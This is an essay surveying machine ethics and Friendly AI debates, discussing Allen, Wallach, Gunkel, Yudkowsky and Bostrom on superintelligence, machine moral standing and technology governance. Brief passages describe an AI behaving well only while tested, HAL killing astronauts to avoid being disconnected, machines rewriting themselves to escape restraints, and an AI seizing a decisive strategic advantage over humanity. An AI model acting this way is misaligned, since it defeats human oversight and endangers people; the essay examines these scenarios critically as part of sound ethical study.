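In a 2012 chapter of the collection *Robot Ethics*, Allen and Wallach summarise *Moral Machines* and reply to objections, including the complaint that it neglected Friendly AI. They place their project between two sets of expectations. Computer scientists have conservative expectations because they are still struggling with basic problems, while people with radical expectations believe that human-like and superhuman systems will arrive in the near future. Allen and Wallach say that a separate community concerned with safety has grown up around each outlook, with machine ethics around the conservative one and Friendly AI, mainly represented by the Singularity Institute, around the radical one.

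They are polite about the Institute's work. They write that goal systems that stay stable in advanced AI, one of Yudkowsky's projects, would be of obvious value for artificial moral agents, but they ask whether anyone will develop them and what other technical advances must come first. Similarly, they write that machine learning would be enormously valuable for teaching machines many skills, including moral decision-making, but they call discussion of how to apply it speculative until sophisticated methods exist. They end by noting more projects on which the two communities could work together and encouraging them to do so.

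Most of this reply is reasonable, and authors are entitled to choose their subject. However, it does not address the complaint about scaling. Allen and Wallach attribute the disagreement to different views of how soon superhuman machines will arrive, but someone who expects them in 2100 could accept all of Muehlhauser and Helm's argument. Unless such machines are impossible, somebody still has to ask whether the methods for weak machines will work in them.

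The treatment of unbuilt techniques also conflicts with Allen's own record. Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* in 2000, when nobody could build a machine that learned morality well. Allen said in the podcast that the paper had argued that neither the top-down nor the bottom-up approach would be enough by itself. When Delphi arrived two decades later, he was annoyed that its designers had ignored this. His complaint was fair, and it makes sense only if people can usefully discuss how to apply a technique before it exists.

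In the podcast, Allen recalled that his and Wallach's chapter answered about half a dozen criticisms, and that he thought the book had already dealt with all but one "in one way or another". The exception came from Deborah Johnson, an ethicist of technology, who asked why they had focused on autonomous machines at all when machines work within social systems that humans largely direct. Wallach remembered critics who thought it a "failure of imagination" not to discuss machines at least as intelligent as people. He accepted that they had said little about such machines and explained that they had treated them as "a distant aspiration".

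### Allen on the singularity

In his December 2011 essay for the New York Times, Allen is sceptical about the singularity because he thinks many of its believers assume too much, beginning with the idea that intelligence is fundamentally computation. He points to work in several fields, from dynamical systems theory to molecular neuroscience, which suggests that a program manipulating symbols with fixed meanings can't reproduce the flexibility of intelligent behaviour.

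This is a good objection to some older kinds of AI, but Allen gives a reason not to rest much on it. He says these fields have also helped people build better computer *simulations* of intelligent agents, and that such simulations will increasingly control machines. That is enough for Muehlhauser and Helm's argument, because their superoptimizer doesn't have to be conscious or understand anything, as long as it is very capable of achieving its goals.

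Allen proposes modest goals for machines that engineers could build within five to ten years, such as a car that checks whether its driver is drunk. A breathalyser wired to the ignition would stop every drunk driver, including one who had a couple of drinks with dinner and now needs to rush a four-year-old to a doctor. Allen would prefer a car that estimates the risk of an accident from the traffic and lets the driver override it, while recording that the driver took responsibility. A theory of superintelligence would not help much in designing that car, but many people would be better off if someone designed it well.

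In the online forum that discussed the essay, Allen defended his priorities with a story from medical ethics. At a meeting a couple of years earlier, ethicists had regretted that they didn't notice the problems with implanting many embryos at once until a woman gave birth to octuplets. They had been busy with human cloning, which was still science fiction. Allen thought robot ethicists were making the same mistake by focusing on robot rights and responsibility. He accepted that people should think about both near and distant problems, and said he was trying to "redress the balance".

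This is his best defence of the book, because attention is limited and a problem that already hurts people has a strong claim on it. The story shows what happens when everybody in a field studies the distant problem, but hardly anyone in machine ethics was studying superintelligence in 2011. The essay also sets its time limit by what engineers could soon build rather than by how long the ethical work would take. If a problem takes twenty years to solve, people who look only ten years ahead will start on it too late.

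Allen was sometimes too cautious about what would happen within his own time frame. In the same forum, he noted that computer programs played the board game Go at an advanced amateur level and called it an open question whether the methods then available could match the best humans. About four years later, in 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo used newer methods, so Allen hadn't been wrong.

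### Allen on Yudkowsky's advice

*Singularity Hypotheses* also includes Yudkowsky's chapter *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), followed by a two-page comment from Allen called "Friendly Advice?". Yudkowsky warns designers against "philosophical failure", which is choosing the wrong target for the machine, and "technical failure", which is wrongly assuming that a system will work as well in new conditions as it did in tests. Allen agrees with both warnings but compares them to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high, which is correct but doesn't tell you what to buy.

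Allen also says that Yudkowsky misdescribes engineering. In Yudkowsky's account, engineers use a rigorous theory to select a design and then build it. Allen replies that they modify inherited designs, then test and refine the results many times. He therefore asks which existing kind of program a designer of Friendly AI should start from. Yudkowsky says that Bayesian probability, a mathematical method of updating beliefs on evidence, is enough for an AI that discovers the orbits of the planets. Allen asks whether it is also suitable for discovering "nice" AI and, if it isn't, why.

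He also complains that Yudkowsky cites nothing later than 2004, although many new books and articles had appeared by 2012, some with quite specific designs for well-behaved machines. He is right about the citations. Much of the chapter comes from an older text of Yudkowsky's, which probably explains the dates but is a poor excuse for not updating the references. The neglect was therefore mutual, since Wallach and Allen gave Friendly AI a few pages and Yudkowsky did not discuss the new work in machine ethics at all.

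Allen's most important objection is to a passage in which Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a time when an AI is superhumanly intelligent. Allen protests that this jumps straight to science fiction without indicating how the AI became so intelligent. He thinks the path matters because the dangers depend on it. An AI that reasons explicitly from principles would probably go wrong in different ways from one that learns by implicit processes, and a superhuman AI that grew out of self-driving cars might bring different risks from one that grew out of military robots.

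This objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's designs than against his warnings. Researchers who don't know which approach will lead to superintelligence can't choose the right design, but they can still prepare for dangers common to all approaches. For example, a rule that is harmless in a care robot becomes dangerous in a successor with enough options, whether a carmaker or an army develops it.

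### Whether to wait for the route

Suppose it will take 20 years to work out how to give a powerful machine good goals, but people will learn how to build such a machine only ten years before it arrives. If they wait until then to start working on its goals, they will finish ten years late. If half of the work is the same however the machine is built, they can do that half beforehand and finish the rest in the remaining ten years. So the value of starting early depends on how much of the work would still be useful if the way of building the machine changed. These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones.

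Some of the work would surely survive, such as asking what we would want a very powerful machine to do. But Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter shows how easy it is to prepare for the wrong kind of AI. In a footnote, they set aside the reinforcement learners of their day, which learn by trying to earn rewards, because they doubted that such systems would become superintelligent. They assumed instead a machine with an explicit formula for valuing outcomes. Today's leading AI developers train large networks on text and then use a good deal of reinforcement learning, and nobody has written a formula for such a model's values that anyone could inspect. The contrast between that assumption and today's systems strongly supports Allen.

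Machine ethicists did not foresee which machines were coming either, even though they worked on near-term ones. Brophy (2025) argues in *Black Box Deployed* that the older criteria for judging artificial moral agents also often assumed a transparent design. Language models don't fit that assumption, because their internal states are opaque and their answers vary at random. Brophy therefore proposes ten new criteria based on how a model functions, including whether its judgments agree with accepted morality and whether it is sensitive to context.

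Studying a weaker AI before building a strong one, which is close to what Wallach and Allen recommended, would avoid some guesswork and expose faults like Delphi's early, when they would do less harm. But engineers can't always tell which of a weak system's good behaviors will carry over to a stronger one, and a sufficiently capable system might behave well only while people were testing it.

Some machine ethicists saw less of a conflict. Steve Torrance wrote in 2012 that the singularity literature may have helped the field by drawing attention to how much more intelligent and autonomous AI could become, especially as AI plays a growing part in designing its successors. He thought the far-reaching consequences made the field's work on friendly AI more urgent. Wallach had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion in Philosophy Now, writing that for the foreseeable future machine morality would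 be mainly about making autonomous systems safe and getting them to reflect human values.

Torrance's view seems better, since an uncertain danger can be a reason to work harder long before anyone knows when it will arrive. But he doesn't say in this remark which work in machine ethics would help with a superintelligence. The care robot's rule passes every test in a home but fails in a superoptimizer, so more of the same work could fail to reduce the danger.

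### What Allen has said since

In May 2022 Allen was unimpressed by language models and thought their limitations were fairly easy to expose. He said that when people and machines interact, "the machines remain fundamentally dumb" while the people adapt. He told a story about a Google game in which a neural network guesses what players are drawing. A friend thought the network was improving as she played, but it learned nothing during the game. She had learned to draw in the way it recognised.

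Allen was more willing than Wallach to believe that people could one day build a full moral agent. Wallach called Allen a functionalist, meaning that he thinks a machine with the right organisation could have a mind, and called himself the sceptic. Wallach considered their failure to explain this disagreement one of the greatest faults of *Moral Machines*. Readers would have learned more about superintelligence from the disagreement than from the book's invented headlines, because it concerns whether machines could ever acquire human moral abilities.

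Allen also admitted that he would not have predicted Apple's voice assistant Siri so soon after the book, which had described the poor state of speech recognition. Much more capable chatbots came after the podcast. The published summary of his August 2025 interview, *Colin Allen* (2025), lists the difficulty of aligning AI with human values and whether AI could surpass people in moral reasoning among the topics, but doesn't include his answers. Allen is not known to have said in 2025 or 2026 whether language models have changed his view of Friendly AI or the singularity.

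## The Machine Question: the moral standing of machines, and Friendly AI

Allen and Yudkowsky both wanted machines to treat people well but disagreed about how to achieve this. In *The Machine Question* (2012), Gunkel asked what people might owe machines. He considered whether a machine could be a moral agent, answerable for what it does, or a moral patient, which people can wrong. He suspected that these were the wrong terms for the question and ended the book without a yes or no answer.

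### Only a tool

People usually think of a computer as a tool. On this view, the people who design and use a program are responsible for any harm it causes, and the program is not. Gunkel calls this the instrumental theory of technology, and he attacked it again two years after the book in *Apocalypse Not*, an essay with Billy Cripe (Gunkel and Cripe, 2014). The essay illustrates the theory with Hall's remark that "People have always been the only 'moral agents'". The remark is a poor illustration, because Hall was describing the past and expected machines to need a conscience of their own. The essay also quotes Deborah Johnson, who is a better example because she applies the theory to future computers too, however independently they behave.

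Gunkel and Cripe reply with Marx's observation that a machine replaces the worker, not the worker's tool. When a customer phones a bank for a loan, the human on the line may just be reading out a program's decision, which makes the human the instrument. Their most dramatic example is the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9 per cent and quickly rebounded. They blame a couple of trading algorithms and say that no human controlled the event or bore responsibility for it.

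These examples show that people have handed decisions to machines, but not that they have handed over responsibility. The bank chose its program and can replace it, so a customer rejected unfairly can complain to the bank. Responsibility for the crash is harder to assign because nobody chose it, but people wrote the trading programs and switched them on. Failing to identify the person at fault doesn't make the programs responsible, just as a bridge isn't to blame for its collapse when investigators can't work out which engineer made the mistake.

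### Agents and patients

Allen's review, also titled *The Machine Question*, gives the lengths of the book's three chapters as 78, 66 and 58 pages, and the longest is on moral agency. Philosophers commonly reserve agency for persons and treat consciousness as part of being a person, but nobody can observe another mind directly. Coeckelbergh (2012), in another review of the book, *David J. Gunkel*, reports Gunkel's complaint on page 64 that people jump from outward behaviour to asserting or denying that a mind is there. Gunkel calls the endless debate that results a "bad infinite", a term he takes from Hegel.

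Functional morality avoids the problem, because an engineer can ask how well a machine makes decisions without asking whether it has a mind. Gunkel objects to this too. According to a reader's notes on the book, *The Machine Question, Gunkel* (2022), he argues that machine ethics judges machines by their effects on people, which makes it human-centred and in practice a slave ethic.

According to Allen, Gunkel accuses him and Wallach on page 105 of an "investigative bait and switch", because they raised the moral status of machines and then backed away from it. Allen answers that moral agents needn't be moral patients, just as one can be a good surgeon without ever having had an operation. This is a weak example, since other people can still wrong the surgeon. A company is a better one, because it can break a promise and pay a fine, but few people think it can suffer. Allen's main point, which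 doesn't depend on the example, is that present machines feel nothing but can do harm, and so need controls whether or not anyone calls them agents.

The chapter on moral patients starts from the animal rights movement. In a 2013 interview, Kellogg's *Do Machines Have Rights?*, Gunkel describes how Jeremy Bentham changed the question from whether animals can reason to whether they can suffer. Most people think it is obvious that machines can't suffer. Gunkel mentions a Japanese company's robot that cries out when dental students drill badly, and says most of the students find the cry "beyond simulation". He argues that if we say the robot isn't really in pain, we could say the same of a mouse or of a lobster in boiling water.

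The comparison leaves out why each one makes its sound. A mouse squeals because of an evolved nervous system that resembles ours and that nobody designed to convince us. Engineers gave the robot its cry so that students would react to it, and it would sound the same whether or not the robot felt anything. The robot might feel something, but its cry is poor evidence of that. Gunkel and Cripe end their essay with the same kind of poor evidence. They ask Cleverbot, an online chatbot, whether it is a moral being, and it replies that it is.

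Gunkel has better support in an essay by Daniel Dennett, who tried on paper to design a computer that feels pain. Dennett concluded that it couldn't be done, because nobody has a clear enough concept of pain to build it. That is a good reason to be unsure about every machine. But a 2012 review of the book on the blog Conscious Entities points out that AI research and brain scanners have begun to let scientists study other minds, so people may not have to stay equally unsure about everything.

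### Why he gives no answer

Gunkel calls his method deconstruction, a term from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Conscious Entities explains it as removing the construction that people have put on a subject. A deconstructor looks for a pair of terms in which one ranks above the other. Here agent ranks above patient, because moral philosophers have mostly asked who can act rightly. Defenders of animals reverse the order and begin with patients. Gunkel thinks this changes too little, because somebody still has to decide which beings count as patients. He wants a concept that doesn't depend on the pair.

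He finds one in Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the ethical relationship comes before any knowledge of the other party. Suppose the tablet robot speaks to the elderly woman every morning. She has to answer it, ignore it or switch it off long before anyone settles whether it has experiences. On Levinas's account, her response comes first, and people work out afterwards who was the agent and who the patient. Levinas was writing about human beings and what he called the face of the other, but Coeckelbergh reports that Gunkel eventually allows that "anything might take on a face" (p. 179).

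This explains why Gunkel won't say yes or no. With either answer, he would be judging machines by rules that humans wrote. He thinks drawing the line is itself wrong. On page 207 he writes that whenever philosophers separate "us" from "them" they end up fabricating machines. Descartes, for example, put animals outside morality by calling them machines. "Machine" then becomes a name for whatever is outside, so asking whether machines belong inside is like asking whether outsiders are insiders.

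The argument relies on two meanings of "machine". If the word means anything that people exclude, the question has no answer. But the tablet robot is a machine in the ordinary sense, and people could decide to include it, as many have decided to include dogs. Allen objects to much the same thing when he calls Gunkel's machine "a philosophical will-o'-the-wisp".

Gunkel's model for how to live in the meantime is Descartes, who followed the norms of his society while his philosophical doubts remained open (pp. 212–213). In their 2014 essay, Gunkel and Cripe say that people will have to ask the question repeatedly, in particular circumstances, and that every answer will be provisional.

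Outside the book, he comes closer to saying that machines have moral standing. In *Morality for robots?*, a September 2012 news item from The Kurzweil Library, he says this century will have to consider doing for intelligent machines what the last one did for animals. He told Kellogg that the moral community has widened from free men to include slaves, women and animals, and that anyone who follows this reasoning consistently must accept rights for machines. But each of those groups had its own case for inclusion. Women had the same moral capacities as men, and animals can suffer, so machines need a reason too.

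In his 2019 lecture *The Other Question*, Gunkel separates whether robots *can* have rights from whether they *should*. The distinction is useful because a parliament could grant rights to a robot that feels nothing, or refuse them to one that suffers.

### What the reviewers made of it

The reviewers all noticed the missing answer but disagreed about how much it mattered. Allen calls the book "a kind of philosophical perpetual motion machine". Gunkel admits it contains no practical advice, and Allen complains that Gunkel also ignores the roboticists. He doesn't mention such people as Ronald Arkin, who proposed a control system meant to make battlefield robots less likely than soldiers to commit war crimes, or Noel Sharkey, who thinks such robots see too poorly to tell soldiers from civilians. Allen still credits Gunkel with connecting robot ethics to much wider questions in ethics than earlier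 writers had.

Conscious Entities calls the retreat to Descartes "a bit of a cop-out", but its stronger objection is to Gunkel's treating membership of the moral community as something people can give or withhold, rather like the vote. The reviewer replies that when women and ethnic minorities won equal standing, other people were recognising a fact about them. Gunkel also reports Anne Foerst's proposal to make personhood something people assign. The reviewer is especially uneasy about this proposal because concentration camp guards could then claim to have withdrawn personhood from their victims.

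Levinas gives Gunkel an answer to this, since for Levinas the victim has a claim on the guard before the guard decides anything. But Gunkel weakens that answer on page 215, where he writes that "we, and we alone" are responsible for deciding who belongs. Coeckelbergh is much more sympathetic to the project and calls the book a "tour de force", but he says the same passage makes Gunkel as human-centred as the people he criticises.

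Coeckelbergh also asks what it would be like to meet a machine with a face. Levinas wrote after the Second World War about violence that people had seen. Most people have lived with animals and know how to hurt them, but few have any experience of intelligent robots, and Gunkel never says what harm could come to one. Until somebody describes that harm, it is hard to see what the woman would owe the tablet robot.

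### Friendly AI, the singularity and the invasion

None of the three reviewers mentions Friendly AI or the singularity, so if Gunkel discusses either subject in the book, he probably does so in passing. Allen in particular had good reason to notice, since he was commenting on Yudkowsky's work in the same year. A blog post about the book at 21st Century Tech moves from Gunkel's treatment of Asimov's laws to Kurzweil's forecast that machines will surpass us, but the blogger may have added the reference to Kurzweil.

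Gunkel had probably come across the idea. He edited the proceedings of a 2012 symposium, *The Machine Question*, with Joanna Bryson and Steve Torrance (Gunkel, Bryson and Torrance, 2012). Torrance, a machine ethicist, thought the singularity literature made work on friendly AI more urgent.

Gunkel and Cripe's 2014 essay has a joking subtitle about learning to love the machine and a section called "The Rise of the Machines". They mention Kurzweil and Moravec once, together with the roboticist Rodney Brooks, as evidence that fully autonomous machines "on par with human capabilities" are becoming science fact. They don't discuss self-improvement or ask what such machines might do next.

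Gunkel and Cripe describe a 2012 General Electric advertisement in which famous film robots travel to a hangar to see a new kind of machine. They write that "we are, in fact, in the midst of an invasion", though it doesn't look like the usual robot apocalypse. They mean that software already makes more than 70 per cent of stock market trades, recommends what people watch, marks essays and writes sports reports. People can either treat these programs as tools, which Gunkel and Cripe say creates a new class of slaves, or consider rights for them.

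Yudkowsky was worried about machines that improve themselves. The programs in this invasion do well or badly at jobs that people gave them, and none of them improves itself. Neither of the two options would have prevented the Flash Crash. An exchange could do more by stopping trade whenever prices fall too fast, and it could do so without deciding what a trading program is owed.

Unlike Wallach and Allen, Gunkel doesn't defer the question of superintelligence as speculative. He told Kellogg that people shouldn't wait for a machine like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, before thinking about machine rights. He doesn't treat the question as part of present design either, since he gives no advice on design. He hardly seems to treat machines as a danger. Coeckelbergh points out that he relies on one assumption he shares with believers in the singularity. Though suspicious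 of such stories, Gunkel seems to accept that machines will keep getting more intelligent until people have to grant them moral standing.

### Is a Friendly AI a slave?

Gunkel and Cripe say that machine ethicists want to protect people from machines, and that their work is therefore "little more than" the responsible programming of machines by some humans for the sake of others. They call the result a slave ethic, a phrase that the philosopher Kari Gwen Coleman had used approvingly for her own proposal.

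The charge seems to apply even better to Friendly AI. Rubin (2011) quotes Yudkowsky's intuitive definition of friendliness, which covers whatever "a human would view as benevolent, rather than malevolent". A designer of Friendly AI tries to shape the machine's wants to benefit us. An ordinary slave can at least resent the master, but a Friendly AI would be designed not to. Gunkel does not draw this conclusion. It is an inference from his and Cripe's argument, and they never name Yudkowsky or Friendly AI.

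Whether it is wrong to make a machine serve people depends largely on whether the machine can be wronged. Bryson argues in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots should be "servants you own", but says that she by no means wants people to own people. Brooks, whom Gunkel and Cripe quote, sees nothing wrong with making a refrigerator work all day, but he expects trouble with machines that have emotions and that people empathise with. If a Friendly AI has no more experience than a refrigerator, the word "slave" is only a figure of speech. It might have no experience at all, because Muehlhauser and Helm's superoptimizer needs only to be extremely good at achieving its goals.

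If it does have experiences, the charge deserves a proper answer. Someone who drugs a neighbour until he enjoys cleaning her house wrongs him by destroying the wishes he already had. The designers of a new AI override nobody's wishes, because the AI doesn't exist until they build it. They also can't avoid influencing its wishes, since an AI built without attention to its goals will still end up with some. Unlike a slave-owner, Yudkowsky also wanted an AI that could correct its programmers' moral mistakes, which might include their view of AIs.

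This answer doesn't remove the whole worry. Many people would object to breeding a human being who was happy only when serving others, even though doing so would take nothing from anyone who already existed. A Friendly AI might also never complain. When a reader of Conscious Entities suggested that machines should claim their rights before anyone grants them, Gunkel replied that excluded people had usually spoken for themselves but animals had not. We could learn even less from a Friendly AI's silence than from an animal's, because the AI's designers would have chosen what it wanted to say.

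Developers could also wrong such a machine in ways that have little to do with its goals. Suppose they run and delete ten million test versions, and there is a 0.1 per cent chance that these versions can suffer. By the strict arithmetic that Yudkowsky mentioned for human lives, this is as bad as doing the same to 10,000 beings that certainly can suffer. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses the moral status of AIs, separately from its section on keeping them safe. Friendly AI theorists therefore didn't assume that machines can't matter. Allen complained that Yudkowsky overlooked others' work, and the same complaint would be fair against Gunkel here.

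### HAL and the right to switch it off

A dangerous machine has to be made safe whatever its moral standing, as HAL shows. In the film, HAL learns that two astronauts plan to disconnect it, kills one of them and three others who are hibernating, and locks the survivor, David Bowman, out of the ship. Bowman gets back in and shuts down HAL's higher functions. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* reports that Gunkel asks whether HAL is responsible for the deaths and whether Bowman had the right to disconnect it.

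Bowman surely had the right to disconnect HAL. If HAL is a tool, he repaired a faulty one, and if HAL is a person, he defended himself against someone who had killed four people and was trying to kill him. HAL's standing still makes some difference to how he should do it. If HAL is a person, but not if it is a tool, Bowman ought to cause it as little fear as he can and restore its mind later if that becomes safe.

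Self-defence justifies less against a machine that hasn't done anything. It is wrong to rewrite a stranger's mind because he could turn violent one day, and if an AI is a person, the same presumably applies to an AI that is already running. But before the AI exists there is no mind to rewrite, so anyone who thinks machines might be moral patients has an extra reason to get the machines' goals right at the start. Yudkowsky had given the same advice, but to protect people.

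The slave charge also assumes that people will stay in control. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has the opposite worry. His paper, *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023), draws on Marvin Minsky's remark that, if we are lucky, superintelligent machines might decide to keep us as pets. A friendly superintelligence might look after people very well and still make the decisions.

It could then also decide who belongs to the moral community. Gunkel writes that this decision is up to us alone, which is a heavy responsibility and becomes a frightening idea once something else holds the power. People subject to that power would want their moral standing to rest on facts about them that no decision could change, such as their ability to suffer. Conscious Entities raised a similar objection, and it is a better reason to reject Gunkel's view than his lack of a yes or no answer.

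## A Dangerous Master: superintelligence among other emerging technologies

In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach asks whether people have enough control over technology to decide much about it. Gunkel had assumed that people would go on deciding which machines belong to the moral community. Wallach's title comes from Christian Lous Lange, a Norwegian peace activist of the 1920s, who thought technology made a good servant but a dangerous master.

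Wallach presented the book on its publication day in a June 2015 talk, which Carnegie Council's *A Dangerous Master* (2015) reproduces. He predicted that new technologies would cause far more social disruption, economic and health crises, environmental damage and personal tragedies over the next 20 years. He hoped the prediction would make people act and prove him wrong.

### Why Wallach expected more disasters

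Wallach argues that people depend on complex systems they barely understand. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, three components failed at once. The engineers had planned for each failure but not for that combination, and Wallach says they couldn't have checked every combination. A plant with 1,000 components has about 166 million possible sets of three. He borrows Charles Perrow's term "normal accident" for accidents like this, which happen even though nobody has done anything wrong.

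He also thinks that innovation is speeding up while oversight falls behind, and he calls the result a "techstorm". In Mic's *If You Don't Fear a Robot Takeover*, he gives the example of small drones. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the aviation regulator over privacy, and according to Wallach the regulator used this as an excuse to do nothing. Congress then made it write rules, which it did slowly. Companies that wanted to deliver by drone challenged the rules immediately, and meanwhile drones were coming down on the White House lawn.

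Each technology also has dangers of its own. For example, an amateur biologist might create a pathogen at home, or a new gene-editing method might spread before anyone knows its side effects.

The science writer Ronald Bailey disagreed. His review, summarised in Reason's *Ronald Bailey Says Let the Techstorm Rip*, argues that history suggests there will be fewer disasters. The evidence since 2015 is mixed. In the preface to a new paperback edition, Wallach (2024) finds no clear evidence that a genetically modified organism has caused a major crisis. He had expected a worldwide pandemic but did not know when it would come, and he says new technology's main role in the COVID-19 pandemic was to provide vaccines.

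Bailey's argument from history works for most technologies, because engineers and regulators learn from accidents. But people can only study disasters that somebody survived, so a long record of recovery doesn't show how likely an unrecoverable disaster is.

### Changing course before it is too late

In 1980 David Collingridge described a dilemma. A technology is easiest to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time people find out, it is so entrenched in the economy that controlling it is extremely difficult. Wallach rejects the choice between acting too early and acting too late. He says every technology has inflection points, when a small change of direction leads in time to a very different destination. A ship that alters course by one degree, for example, is about 52 miles from its original line after 3,000 miles.

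One of his inflection points is the US Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that nobody could patent human genes. Companies were then thought to hold patents on about 44 per cent of them. Another is health authorities' effort to prepare for a flu pandemic after the bird flu and swine flu outbreaks.

Wallach wants engineers, lawyers and the public to use such moments in several ways. The last column of the table is not his.

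| Remedy | Wallach's example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Act at inflection points | The ruling on gene patents | Somebody recognises the moment in time |
| Build in a safeguard | Nanomachines with a part that a known chemical dissolves | The machine can't remove or replace the part |
| Make responsibility a design requirement | Engineers settle in advance who answers for a failure | Somebody can still hold them to it afterwards |
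| Study social effects alongside the technology | The US nanotechnology programme, which spent 0.3 per cent of its budget on this | The findings arrive before the product |
| Declare some uses evil in themselves | Robots that choose and kill their own targets | Nearly everyone obeys |
| Coordinate the overseers | A committee for AI and robotics | The committee has time to act and others listen |

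Wallach developed the last remedy, governance coordinating committees, with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. Each committee would watch a whole field, look for gaps in its oversight and bring the interested parties together to fill them. The committees would avoid new regulations where they could and favour "soft governance", such as industry standards, professional codes and insurance policies. Wallach concedes that soft governance is harder to enforce, that some areas still need law, and that nobody has settled who would pay for the committees or why anyone should obey them. According to a review in Issues in Science and Technology (2016), "accomplished elders" would lead the committees, and panels of ordinary citizens would advise lawmakers.

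According to the review, Wallach wants to slow technology to a "humanly manageable pace", at which individuals, institutions and governments can make informed decisions about a technology as it develops. He doesn't want to slow every technology, and in the talk he says public policy should also stimulate useful ones that stagnate.

### The friendly sceptic

Wallach discusses the singularity in the talk as part of the argument that innovation is speeding up. He says some people think progress is exponential and heading for an intelligence explosion, and that scholars tend to doubt it. Calling himself "your friendly skeptic", he expects remarkable benefits from engineering but is deeply sceptical that people know enough about intelligence to build a machine that equals humans, let alone far exceeds them. He gives no date or probability. He thinks the important question for oversight is how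 fast technology is actually accelerating.

He mentions two grounds for doubt, which are that past predictions have failed and that complexity will thwart easy progress. The second fits badly with the rest of his case, because he tells the same audience that complex systems can have properties that none of their parts have. His example is human consciousness, which arises from nerve cells that are not themselves conscious. If complexity can produce consciousness without anyone understanding how, engineers might also build a very capable machine before they can explain intelligence.

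Dan Gordon considers this possibility in *Machine Smart*, his 2015 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He writes that intelligence might emerge when a learning program becomes large enough, though he saw no sign of this in IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Language models have since become far more capable, largely through more data and computing power, while their inner workings have remained opaque. This doesn't prove that superintelligence will follow, but it makes Wallach's argument from ignorance weaker than it looked in 2015.

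In the talk, Wallach gives the singularity two paragraphs, while robotic weapons get four and several minutes of questions. The book covers genomics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and geoengineering as well as AI. Don Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, listed the topics of two late chapters for his students in *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13* (2021). His topics for chapter 12 are autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and service robots, though its title, "Terminating the Terminator", suggests a robot uprising. For chapter 13 he lists kill switches, engineering that takes account of values, moral machines and ways of making systems resilient. Neither list includes superintelligence, and neither does his outline of the first two chapters.

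Bostrom's book had come out the year before. In the talk, Wallach mentions Bostrom once, as the man he would debate the next day about machines taking people's jobs. Friendly AI doesn't come up, and neither Howard's outlines nor the 2016 review mentions it or Bostrom. *A Dangerous Master* therefore probably discusses them only briefly, if at all.

Nanotechnologists had imagined tiny machines that copy themselves until they have eaten all the carbon-based matter on the planet and left only "grey goo". Wallach says that nobody is making such machines yet, but he still suggests giving them a part that dissolves. He offers no remedy specific to superintelligence, perhaps because a safeguard is much harder to imagine for a machine that can redesign itself.

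Wallach comes closest to a proposal specific to superintelligence when he suggests building sensitivity to moral considerations into computers and aligning their values with human ones. He says this is what he called moral machines in his previous book. He would have recommended it for the tablet robot anyway, and it doesn't depend on anything he writes about the singularity.

### Wallach on the singularity, 2007 to 2024

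Wallach had discussed the subject with believers eight years earlier, when he spoke at the second Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. The Singularity Institute convened the summit, and about 600 people came, according to Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* The IEET announcement, *Wendell Wallach on the Singulairty*, gives the talk's main title as "The Road to Singularity" and mentions "technological thresholds". BioEdge's *Is Your Toaster a Moral Agent?*, an undated report that probably describes this talk, says he discussed artificial moral agents. He asked whether a machine might gain a moral advantage from having no emotions to hijack it, and he acknowledged that empathy would be hard to program.

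In a list of nine remedies, Wallach (2011) also proposes to "monitor when major technological thresholds are about to be crossed". The list dates from about the time he and Allen replied to their critics. In the abstract of a February talk, *A dangerous master* (University of Waterloo, 2016), he calls the singularity the "symbolic, yet speculative" picture of a total loss of control. He thought unemployment was the more immediate worry.

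He explained his priorities more fully in a lecture from about 2018, which the Carnegie Council also published. He says he plays superintelligence down because "we have a lot of thresholds to cross before then" and because people lose sight of present problems when it dominates the conversation. His example is a robot whose patient refuses her medicine.

But the people watching the thresholds have to know which ones matter. An AI system crosses a threshold when it can write good poems and another when it can design its own successor, but only the second calls for an immediate decision about runaway improvement. Judging which thresholds matter means thinking about what might come next, so Wallach's monitoring plan requires some of the speculation he plays down.

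In the lecture, Wallach also describes how Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, introduced the phrase "value alignment" for making AI systems share human values. Russell at first proposed that machines could learn those values by observing people. Wallach told him that this sounded like a bottom-up approach to machine morality, and Russell had no idea what he meant. They later ran three workshops together, using some of Elon Musk's donation to the Future of Life Institute, to get computer scientists, philosophers and engineers talking to one another.

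Wallach regarded value alignment as machine ethics under a new name. He was right about methods, since both fields study how a machine can learn what people value. His view is less convincing about the problem, because value alignment also deals with machines that might rewrite themselves to escape their restraints, which the tablet robot can't do.

In Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), Wallach recalled that participants in the workshops disagreed about means. The computer scientists focused on the singularity and what they could solve technically, while the philosophers thought society would have to manage much of it. He complained that talk of alignment had pushed the philosophers aside for a while. His point is valuable because even a perfect method of aligning AI is useless if a company in a hurry skips it, and Friendly AI theorists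 had written much more about designing the machine than about restraining its makers.

The rise of language models didn't change Wallach's mind about superintelligence. He considered rewriting *A Dangerous Master* for the new edition but added only an introduction, because he thought the foundational issues had changed little. In it, dated November 2023, he writes that progress in machine learning "reawakened speculative nightmares" about superintelligent AI. ChatGPT, he says, produces insightful words without understanding their depth. That may be true, but Muehlhauser and Helm's superoptimizer doesn't need such understanding to be dangerous. Wallach regrets having said too little about the power of technology companies, and in the 2024 interview he complains that AI safety gets hardly any money compared with the billions going into new models.

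### Could a committee catch a superintelligence?

Wallach's remedies depend on people noticing danger early, or at least getting another chance after the first accident. Bostrom thought superintelligence might allow neither. As Gordon summarises him, an AI might improve itself within seconds, hours or days, gain a "decisive strategic advantage" over every rival and then control humanity's future. This would be an extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma, because people would have almost no time to act after the first clear sign of danger.

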